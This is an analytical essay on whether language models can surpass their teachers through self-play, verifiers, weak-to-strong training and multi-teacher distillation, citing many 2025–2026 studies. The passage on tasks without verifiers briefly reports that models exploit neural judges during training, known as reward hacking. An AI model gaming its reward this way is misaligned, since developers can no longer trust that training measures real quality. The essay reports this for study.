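The 7B Coder model finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Most of its gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code. But the gains depended heavily on the base model. The 14B model started no higher than the 7B model and improved more. Llama improved least, and gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written problems, which raised its score by 4.5 points. The loop seems to build mostly on abilities the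 models acquired in their original training, so it is hard to say how far a line of models could go from a poor starting point.

Later projects have tried to extend self-play beyond code. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model that sets questions and a model that answers them start as copies of the same base model and improve together without human-written questions or answers. They use an external search tool, so they can learn facts that neither copy knew. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) distinguishes "grounded" self-play, such as Absolute Zero, from an "ungrounded" method called R-Zero, in which a model generates both the questions and the answers. The paper proposes stabilizing R-Zero with a small number of human examples. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the question-setter and the solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing. As these methods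 move further from code, they rely more on a model's judgment to assess answers, which Absolute Zero could check by running a program.

Proofs in formal mathematics can be checked as strictly as moves in chess. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's series of theorem provers combined synthetic proofs, filtering by the checker, reinforcement learning and search. It also describes an earlier project that trained a model on the detailed records a proof checker produces while processing human proofs. This raised the share of held-out theorems the model could prove from 32% to 48%. The records contain intermediate steps that people leave out, so the checker's computation produced useful training data without a second teacher.

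### A student that surpasses one weaker teacher

A student can also surpass a single teacher without a verifier if it already knows more than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained large models on labels produced by much smaller ones. The small models stood in for people, to test whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The models differed in size but shared GPT-4's general architecture and training data, so the experiment comes close to testing a single line of models.

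The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. They used its predictions, mistakes included, to train the large one, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

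On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at about GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer.

These students' results are consistent with the proof that an imitator can't beat its best source, because the proof assumes unlimited data and a student that fits the data as well as possible. Burns and colleagues note that with infinite data, their students should also copy the teacher perfectly, including its errors. The students beat their teachers because they trained briefly on limited data and already had a good grasp of the tasks. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's performance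 often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in theory. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree, but a poor teacher or too much training limits the gain.

So one weaker teacher can be enough to bring out knowledge a student already has. A company working alone could use its current model this way to help train a larger successor. This result doesn't explain where the larger model's knowledge comes from. In these experiments, it came from text people had written, some of it much better than the teacher's labels.

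The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a related argument about human data. Its page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes an AI learning to predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote down. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but an AI that knew them would predict his notes better, so training would favour learning them. The argument works because the motion of Mars determined what Brahe wrote. It applies to AI-generated text only if that text records something outside the model, such as the result of running a program. According to the page, though, models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's laws in practice.

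### The mathematics results of 2026

The most impressive recent evidence comes from research mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved or made substantial progress on problems that had been open for decades. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics.

OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade in August, before releasing the model. According to Quartz (2026), the release included complete Lean proofs of all ten. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, but that the model generated the mathematical arguments. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but didn't say how many other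 problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

On October 6, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unnamed, unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says it expanded this kind of test because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy to measure further progress. A typical result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

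Lean proofs exist for only about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of the claims. Even a complete Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new.

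If even a modest share of these proofs hold up, they are important evidence about Clark's question. Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the model can't simply have chosen among answers in its training data. The results make it hard to argue that models trained largely on existing text can't produce new knowledge. They also show how valuable a verifier is, because a developer can generate thousands of attempts and have a program check many of them.

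The results don't show that one line of models was enough. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data, which may include text from other developers' models. Such text could have been included by accident, as apparently happened with DeepSeek-V3-Base. It is also unclear how much of the model's ability came from training on checked proofs. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and the number of problems attempted, but these don't establish whether one line was enough. Testing that would require two models with the same training, except that only one had learned from other developers' outputs.

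### Tasks that nothing can check

The most obvious objection is that many important tasks have no verifier. A program can check a formal proof, but it can't reliably check an essay, a business strategy or a political judgement. Even OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that research-level proofs in ordinary mathematical language are hard to check without experts.

When right answers are rare, a verifier that makes mistakes can let many wrong answers into the training data. In the earlier example, 64 attempts included about 3 right answers and 61 wrong ones. If the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 3 of each, so about half of the new training data is wrong. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts. DeepSeek-AI avoided using neural networks as judges for reasoning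 tasks because models tend to find ways to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking. When it later trained the full DeepSeek-R1 model, it used such judges for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Defenders of the one-line view can reply that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, but DeepSeek's results suggest that the effect is much weaker for tasks less like the ones practised. In Absolute Zero, practice on code improved performance in mathematics, which is close to programming. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to general requests, R1-Zero scored only 24.7, while the full R1 model, which also learned from example conversations and from judges trained on preferences, scored 87.6.

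Another reply is that a model can judge its own outputs, since recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one. To train one of its judges, DeepSeek had its DeepSeek-V3 model compare each pair of responses four times and averaged the results. But averaging does not remove a bias that affects all four judgements. The weak-to-strong experiments are also discouraging, because student models did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task most like judging an essay.

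The case for using a variety of models remains strong for tasks without a good verifier, although a developer may need varied judges more than varied teachers. People can also do some of the judging, at greater expense.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities or narrows them

A deeper objection is that checked practice raises scores without teaching the model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@$k$, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. This is ordinary accuracy when $k = 1$, but a large $k$ shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

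In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

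Training can make a model much more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model would never solve B.

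To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in one set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as then practised, mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. If that is generally true, there is a limit to how much the loop can improve a model, and a developer working alone would need some other way to raise it.

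They also found one such way, which was to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The trained model solved more problems than its base model at every $k$. Another developer's model helped here, but it was also far larger and stronger than the student. The experiment shows that a better teacher can extend a student's range, but it did not test whether several different teachers would do more than one. A leading developer would have no better teacher to learn from, though it could still train a small model on the outputs of its own larger one.

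Although Zhao and some of his colleagues worked on both papers, Absolute Zero doesn't answer the objection. Its tests gave each model one attempt per problem and always took the model's most probable next word, so the results can't show whether the range of problems the models could solve grew or shrank.

A better reply is that a solution found once in 256 attempts is of little practical use unless the user can recognise it, so making it the model's usual answer is a large improvement. This is true, but it doesn't show that training gives the model new abilities. A stronger reply is that the result depends on how researchers train the models. The study used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and its authors left open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes their conclusion. It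 argues that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, in which tasks are chosen or ordered to help the model reach harder ones.

That claim is plausible, because training on a fixed set of problems does nothing to preserve approaches that rarely succeed on them, and the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. A sequence of gradually harder problems could raise a success rate from 0.1% to 1%, and then to a level the model can learn from regularly. AlphaZero had this kind of curriculum automatically, because its opponent was always as strong as it was. Language models don't, and Absolute Zero's reward for setting problems of the right difficulty is one attempt to provide it.

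The mathematics results of 2026 also make it less likely that the ceiling is low. But they can't show whether training raised it, because nobody outside OpenAI can sample the base model thousands of times to see which of the proofs it could already find.

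## The view that one developer can produce the variety itself

Even if a student model needs variety, a field with many developers may have no advantage in providing it. If one company can make its own models differ enough to correct and complement each other, step 3 of the argument fails. A company could try this in several ways.

### Varied prompts

The cheapest way for one developer to produce variety is to prompt a single model differently each time. Tencent's researchers did this with Persona Hub, a collection of invented personas that they enlarged by asking a model who might be related to an existing persona, such as a nurse's patient. Clark reported in 2024 that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.9% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, after training on 1.09 million synthetic problems generated this way. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter chat model scored 59.7%,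 and GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the two models that produced the training data, scored 73.4%.

That was an impressive score at the time for such a small model, but the student probably didn't surpass its teachers. It is also unclear how much the personas helped, since Clark gives no score for a student trained on the same number of problems written without personas.

The bigger limitation is that GPT-4o wrote every solution, so a mistake it tends to make with ratios could appear in both a nurse's problem about doses and an architect's problem about roof angles.

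The personas may also be less varied than their number suggests. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes current synthetic personas as often shallow and less diverse than real people. A later collection of 8.3 billion persona records, *MatrAIx* (2026), is meant for simulating users, but some of its records draw on real biographies, reviews and surveys, which add information a model can't get by inventing more characters.

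### Different random starts

A developer can also train the same design several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. The resulting models score about the same but make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their outputs usually helps. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains why this works and how a single student model can learn from their averaged outputs.

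Their explanation is that data often contain several clues to the same answer. People can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels. In their simplified example, each category has two such features. Both appear in 80% of the category's images, only the first in 10% and only the second in 10%.

A network quickly learns one of the two features, and its random starting values determine which. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Too few images remain to teach the network the other feature, so it memorises them. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images and about 90% on new ones. A network with different starting values may learn the other feature. With ten networks, the chance that they all learned the same feature for a given category is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%, so together they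 have almost certainly learned both.

The student can learn both features from the networks' averaged probabilities. If a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, a network that recognises cats by their eyes will assign the car's image a small probability of being a cat. To reproduce that probability, the student has to learn to recognise cats' eyes, even if it already labels every training image correctly. This kind of teaching is easier in-house, because a developer can seldom see a rival's probabilities.

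Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. One type of network averaged 76.4% accuracy on its own, while ten of them together scored 81.1%. A student network of the same size, trained on the ten networks' averaged output, scored 79.0%. A student trained on the output of one network scored 78.1%, so a single teacher was enough for about two-thirds of the improvement. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the student in effect combines what it learns from its own random start with what its teacher learned.

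The benefit also runs out quickly. Averaging ten students trained on the group's output gave 80.4%, slightly below the original ten networks. The students had already learned most of the same features. On artificial data without several clues to each answer, averaging didn't seem to help.

Random starts therefore help models find more of what is already in the data, but can't add anything the data lack. These experiments also used image classifiers. Training a large language model from ten random starts would mean paying ten times for what is usually the most expensive stage.

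### Copies that specialise

Training one base model and then training copies of it differently is much cheaper than training several base models. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with three copies that proposed answers and three that criticised them. The critics read summaries of the other answers and revised their own. The researchers then took a majority vote on the final answers and treated the winner as correct, without using an answer key.

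The researchers then trained each copy on different data. A proposer learned only from its own first answers that agreed with the vote. A critic learned from its own exchanges that ended in the winning answer, including some that began with a wrong answer. For comparison, the researchers trained a single model on the winning answers and had copies of it debate.

After one round of training, the separately trained copies scored higher than the single trained model on MATH problems from the three easiest levels. The scores were 60.6% against 56.8% with GPT-3.5, 57.4% against 52.4% with Llama 3, and 58.8% against 56.8% with Microsoft's Phi-3. These differences aren't large relative to the standard error of each score, which is about two percentage points.

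The comparison over several rounds is more informative. Phi-3's score rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single trained model stopped improving after one round and then got worse, while its answers became more alike. This is fairly good evidence that variety helps a developer keep improving its models by training them on their own output, and that this variety can come from copies of one model.

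Subramaniam and colleagues also tested two ways to produce variety without training the copies separately, and both did worse than separate training. In the first, they gave each copy of Llama 3 a different identity and role in its prompt. The group scored 50.8%, slightly below the 51.6% from an ordinary debate among untrained copies. In the second, they raised the temperature to make the single trained model's answers more varied.

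In their explanation, identical copies first come to differ by chance. Each copy trains on the questions it answers correctly, so a small lead in one topic tends to grow. In their mathematical model, a copy with skills of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 in three topics would move to about 0.367, 0.317 and 0.317 after one round. Different copies would happen to lead in different topics, so they would drift apart. However, the model keeps each copy's total skill fixed, so it explains why the copies diverge but not why the group improves.

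This case for in-house variety has two problems. First, the majority still decides what counts as correct, so a mistake that most copies share goes into the training data. Second, the method produces a group of models that debate, and the group costs much more to train and run than one model. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest distilling the debate into a single model, but their results are for the group.

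AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used specialised copies several years earlier. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so a program that practises only against its latest version can lose the ability to beat older strategies. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents had to do well against the whole league, including past versions, while "exploiter" agents looked for weaknesses in the others.

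AlphaStar's league shows that a developer can deliberately create opponents that expose its model's mistakes. But the main agents learned by playing against these opponents, not by imitating them, and the rules of the game determined who won. AlphaStar also began by imitating human games, so some of its variety came from human players rather than DeepMind.

### Specialists merged into one student

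Several developers now train a specialist model for each subject and then combine the specialists' abilities in one student model. In the simplest version, the developer trains the specialists by reinforcement learning, has them write answers, and trains the student on those answers. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, as an example. The student sees only the specialists' answers, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

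Ma and colleagues, at Xiaomi and Peking University, use a method called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The developer first trains a base model on examples from every subject and makes several copies of the trained model. It then turns each copy into a specialist in one subject by reinforcement learning, using a reward that suits the subject, such as an answer key for mathematics or a test suite for software. Finally, a student model writes answers and the specialists assess them.

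The student starts as another copy of the same model. When it writes an answer to a mathematics problem, the mathematics specialist reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. For a token $y_t$, the training signal is

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 20%. If the specialist would have given it 60%, the signal is about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. At 2%, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically gives one score to a whole answer, so scoring each token gives much more information about where the student went wrong.

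Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of producing one model that is good at mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. They started every method from the same Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. On their scale, 0 means no better than that starting model, and 1 means as good as each specialist in its own subject:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |
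| Reinforcement learning in one subject after another | 0.78 |
| Train on answers the specialists wrote | 0.82 |
| Add the specialists' parameter changes together | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning in all subjects at once | 0.88 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |

The student was slightly worse overall than each specialist in that specialist's subject. But it would probably beat every specialist on a test of all three subjects, and would then have surpassed its sources in the sense Zhang and colleagues defined. This would be skill selection, because the developer sends each question to the teacher that performs best in that subject.

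Xiaomi also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks, though never by more than 1.8 points, and did worse on the other two. For a later model, MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi added a reward for correct results so that no single teacher's ability would limit the student, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). With that reward, the student no longer learns only by imitation and gets some of the benefit of a verifier.

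These results are good evidence that one company can create useful differences among its models and combine them, but weaker evidence that the student *needs* varied teachers. Reinforcement learning in all subjects at once used no specialists and still scored 0.88. Ma and colleagues' student did learn faster. It reached the specialist's level in following instructions after about 25,000 samples, while the mixed training needed at least 150,000 in each subject to come close. But the 25,000 excludes the roughly 175,000 answers used to train the specialist.

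*Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) compares specialist teachers with a single general teacher in image generation. A student that learned from four specialists did better on all six measures than one that learned only from the base model, including two measures that none of the specialists had trained for. However, the specialists had received extra training that the base model had not, so the student may have benefited from better teachers as well as more varied ones.

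Developers have adopted the method widely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialists into one student, in place of the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for V3.2. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialist teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) one with twelve. Each Solar prompt goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation teachers do during distillation, although the developer still has to train them.

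Part of the appeal is organisational. Ma and colleagues point out that separate teams can develop the specialists at the same time, with their own data and rewards, and that a failed run delays only one team. A large company can also have the "different groups of people" that Clark thought would create more diversity.

### How different the teachers can be

This method stops working when a teacher is too different from the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics, but the student's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 51.5% to 45.6%. With a variant of the training method that had worked well with the original specialist, the score fell to under 1%. The larger model would have written text so different from the student's that most of its feedback was about what to avoid.

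A company's own closely related models are not necessarily better teachers than anyone else's, because the problem lies partly in the method. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written solutions improved a Qwen model, even though the two models came from different companies and were not closely related. The outside teacher in Ma and colleagues' experiment also came from the same Qwen3 family as the student, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences between developers.

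Better methods can also handle larger differences. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu et al., 2026) studied six specialists that had moved much further from their common starting model. The standard method recovered 30.0% of the specialists' average improvement, the best way of merging parameters recovered 42.3%, and the paper's own method recovered 97.0%. The paper's method first averages the parameters of the original student and all the specialists, which makes the student's likely next words more similar to theirs. It then concentrates on questions that a specialist answered better than the original student did.

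The improvement was fairly small. Across six areas, the original student averaged 70.1, the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own areas, and the final student averaged 73.6. The final student beat the specialist in only one area, perception.

Averaging parameters works only for models with the same architecture, and it works best when they share a starting point. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists from one base model without additional training, but states that training is still necessary when the teachers differ from the student in architecture or size. Companies can therefore combine their own closely related models in ways that often won't work with a rival's, unless both companies have built on the same open-weight model.

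### What one developer cannot easily supply

These models are easy to combine because they share an origin, but for the same reason they also share mistakes. Suppose a flaw in the base model makes every copy wrong on 20% of questions, and each copy is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each copy scores 70%. A majority vote of three scores about 77%, and adding more copies brings the score closer to 80% but never above it.

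In Ma and colleagues' method, only one specialist assesses each answer, so the specialists don't vote. If the mathematics specialist has inherited a mistake from the base model, no other specialist can correct it. Reinforcement learning can remove the mistake while the developer trains the specialist, but only if the reward detects it.

Judging can have the same problem. For tasks that simple rules can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes having the model judge its own answers during training, so that it improves at answering and judging together. DeepSeek says this works well with only a small amount of varied human annotation. But if the model has learned a wrong standard for good answers, it may both write bad answers and approve them. A judge from another developer might be more likely to detect the error.

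A company can reduce these shared errors by training a second base model on different data, perhaps with a different architecture. This is the strongest and most expensive form of in-house variety. Two rival companies will usually each train a base model anyway, while a single company would have to pay for a second one in the hope that its mistakes would differ enough to be useful.

Some differences are harder to reproduce, even with unlimited computing power. Another company may have private documents, records of how millions of people use its products, and its own raters, who judge its models' answers. A developer can license documents and hire a more varied group of raters, but it probably can't buy a competitor's conversations with its users.

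A model can have gaps in its knowledge for reasons other than lacking someone else's data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models, and attributes this to using less computation in training. If that is right, DeepSeek could close much of the gap by training a larger model or training for longer.

Purely in-house examples are also hard to find. Ma and colleagues started with a base model from Alibaba and trained it on instruction-following examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, also started with an Alibaba model. These projects show that one organisation can create and combine specialists, but not how well it would do without anyone else's models.

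None of these studies compares variety within a developer with variety across developers at equal cost. A fair test would train identical students for the same amount of time, some with teachers from a single developer that had tried to make its models different and others with teachers from several developers. The two groups of teachers would need to cost the same and have equally capable members, since otherwise one group might win because it had a better teacher. Without such a test, the best available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that mix different developers' models and from measurements of how often those models make the same mistakes.

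## Whether a mix of teachers beats the best single teacher

A fair experiment compares a student trained on a mix of teachers with a student trained on the same amount of data from the best single teacher. The average teacher is too easy a comparison, because a developer working alone would use the best one. The experiment should also compare the student trained on the mix with the teachers themselves, because a student can learn more from a mix than from any one teacher and still be worse than all of them. Experiments so far only partly meet these conditions.

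### What a weaker teacher adds and costs

Suppose teacher A answers eight of ten questions correctly and teacher B answers six:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 8 |
| Teacher B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Whichever is right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 |

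B can correct two of A's mistakes but makes four others. If the developer picks a teacher at random for each question, the training data will contain seven right answers on average, one fewer than A alone would supply.

The developer needs some way to choose when the teachers disagree. Let $n_{AB}$ be the number of questions both teachers get right, $n_A$ the number only A gets right, and $n_B$ the number only B gets right. If the developer picks the right answer in a fraction $p$ of the disagreements, the data will contain $n_{AB} + p(n_A + n_B)$ right answers. That beats A's score of $n_{AB} + n_A$ only if

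$$p > \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

In the example, the developer has to choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time. When B is the weaker teacher, $n_A$ is larger than $n_B$, so the threshold is always above one half and choosing at random always does worse than using A alone. If B is never right where A is wrong, even perfect choices only match A. So a second teacher is worth having if it is often right where the first is wrong *and* the developer can usually tell when that happens.

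### Mixing without choosing

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had eleven teachers from six developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, write worked solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They then trained each of five students on each teacher's solutions and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. For the mixed datasets, they collected three solutions per teacher for each problem and kept one of the 33, so every training set had 5,000 solutions.

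The table gives the students' average scores. The first column of scores shows the mean of the eleven single-teacher results, calculated here from the paper's figures.

| Student | Mean of single teachers | Best single teacher | Random mix | Selected mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 71.5 | 77.4 | 70.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.6 | 52.0 | 45.7 | 53.2 |
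| Qwen3 4B | 54.3 | 61.9 | 53.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.8 | 34.2 | 27.9 | 34.8 |

Students taught by the random mix all scored six to eight points lower than those taught by the best single teacher. They also scored slightly below the average for students taught by single teachers. If variety alone were useful, a mix of eleven teachers from six developers should have beaten that average. The result resembles the proof that an imitator ends up with the average ability of its sources, although that proof concerns the teachers' own scores, not how well students learn from them.

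The voting theory might have predicted a better result, since the teachers presumably make different mistakes. One possible reason the mix didn't do better is that the solutions are long, and a student that picks the most probable next word isn't taking a vote on final answers.

In *Compete then Collaborate*, Kim (2026) found much the same in programming, on a smaller scale. The teachers were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok, and the main student was a Qwen2.5 Coder model with 7 billion parameters. Kim kept only solutions that passed hidden tests and, when comparing single teachers, used the same 197 problems for each. The student solved 76.7% of 150 test problems before this training, 74.0% after learning from Claude, 70.0% after Codex and 69.3% after Grok. A student trained on verified solutions from all three scored 72.7%.

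The gap between Claude and the pool is only two problems, so it is weak evidence about mixing. More strikingly, every student got worse, even though all the solutions were correct and the teachers were far more capable. A larger student model, with 32 billion parameters, also got worse with each teacher. Kim attributes this to imitation mainly passing on style, which a model that already programs well doesn't need.

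Adding teachers can also reduce performance by itself. *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) reports that an existing method, TinyLLM, performed significantly worse as the number of teachers grew, and attributes this to conflicts between their explanations. The paper proposes merging the explanations into one before training. Other recent methods also coordinate the teachers first. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026), the teachers build a solution together step by step, while *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) combines feedback between teachers with scores from several judges. Researchers who specialise in multi-teacher training evidently expect little from simply pooling the outputs.

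### The strongest model may not be the best teacher

The better model is often not the better teacher, contrary to the assumption in the example with ten questions. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1 on the benchmarks and Alibaba's much smaller QwQ-32B scored 85.2. Yet the Qwen2.5 7B student reached 52.0 with QwQ-32B as its teacher and only 47.3 with DeepSeek-R1. The smallest teacher, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, was the best for two of the five students. Across all the pairs, a teacher's own score did not predict well how its students would do.

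In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found the same with more data per teacher. They trained a Qwen2.5 7B model on 31,600 examples from one teacher at a time and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. When they trained it on mathematics problems, the student averaged 44.2 with answers written by QwQ-32B, 41.6 with DeepSeek-R1 and 30.6 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Yet DeepSeek-R1 itself clearly outscored QwQ-32B on several of these benchmarks, by 23 points on one. They then used QwQ-32B as the only teacher for a dataset of 1.2 million examples, and the student they trained on it was the best model of its size among those with public training data.

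The text may be too unlike the student's own, as with the larger teacher that Ma and colleagues tried. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3, higher than QwQ-32B, but every student trained on its output scored 10 to 13 points lower than the same student trained on QwQ-32B's. Yang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning style was too unfamiliar to the students. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a similar conflict between how distinctive a teacher is and how well the student can adapt to it.

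This is a problem for the idea that models from separate developers make a better mix. The differences that give a rival's model other knowledge and other mistakes may also make its text harder to learn from. But who developed a model doesn't reliably predict how well a student will learn from it. The Llama student learned best from a Qwen model and almost as well from DeepSeek-R1, and both taught it better than Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built from Llama.

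The choice of *questions* involves a similar trade-off. Guha and colleagues ranked sources of programming questions by how well a student did after training on each, then built datasets of equal size from the top one, two, four, eight or sixteen sources. The student averaged 41.3 with two sources and 36.4 with sixteen. Because each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, the drop doesn't show that variety itself is harmful, only that any benefit from variety was smaller than the loss of quality.

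### Choosing among the teachers

The selected mix in the first experiment did much better than the random one. To choose a solution, Yang and colleagues looked for text that the student would seldom write but could plausibly have written. For each token, they calculated its *surprisal*, which is higher the less probable the student thought it was, and its *rank* among all the tokens the student might have written next. They then divided the total rank by the total surprisal:

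$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

A low ratio is good. If the student gives a token a probability of 5% but ranks it second, the ratio for that token is $2/3.0 \approx 0.7$. A token the student was already 90% sure of has a ratio of about 9.5, and the student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.1% that ranks 50th has a ratio of about 7.2, because it is too unfamiliar to the student. The method doesn't check whether the solution is right.

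With this selection, four of the five students scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than with their best single teacher, and the fifth scored 0.5 points lower. The selected mix beat the random mix by much more, 6 to 9 points. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from selection, and the selected mix is about as good as the best single teacher.

Even the small remaining gain may not come from having different teachers. The developer picked from 33 solutions to each problem, and picking the most suitable of 33 solutions by one teacher might also help. The method is still useful because it is hard to guess in advance which teacher will suit a student. But the highest score any student reached was 78.6, below the strongest teacher's 92.3.

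Guha and colleagues found that removing wrong answers didn't help. They generated twice as many mathematics answers as they needed and kept half. The student averaged 41.6 when they chose the half at random and 40.0 when a GPT model chose the answers it judged correct. A wrong answer may still contain mostly useful reasoning, and filtering may remove the harder questions.

The clearest success for a mix comes from a task where the teachers have very different strengths. In *Multilingual Arbitration*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2025) trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on 70,000 prompts in seven languages. The teachers included Aya 23 itself, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, and models specialised in one language or a group of languages. In the most successful version, several teachers answered each prompt, and a separate reward model, which scores answers, chose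 one for the training data.

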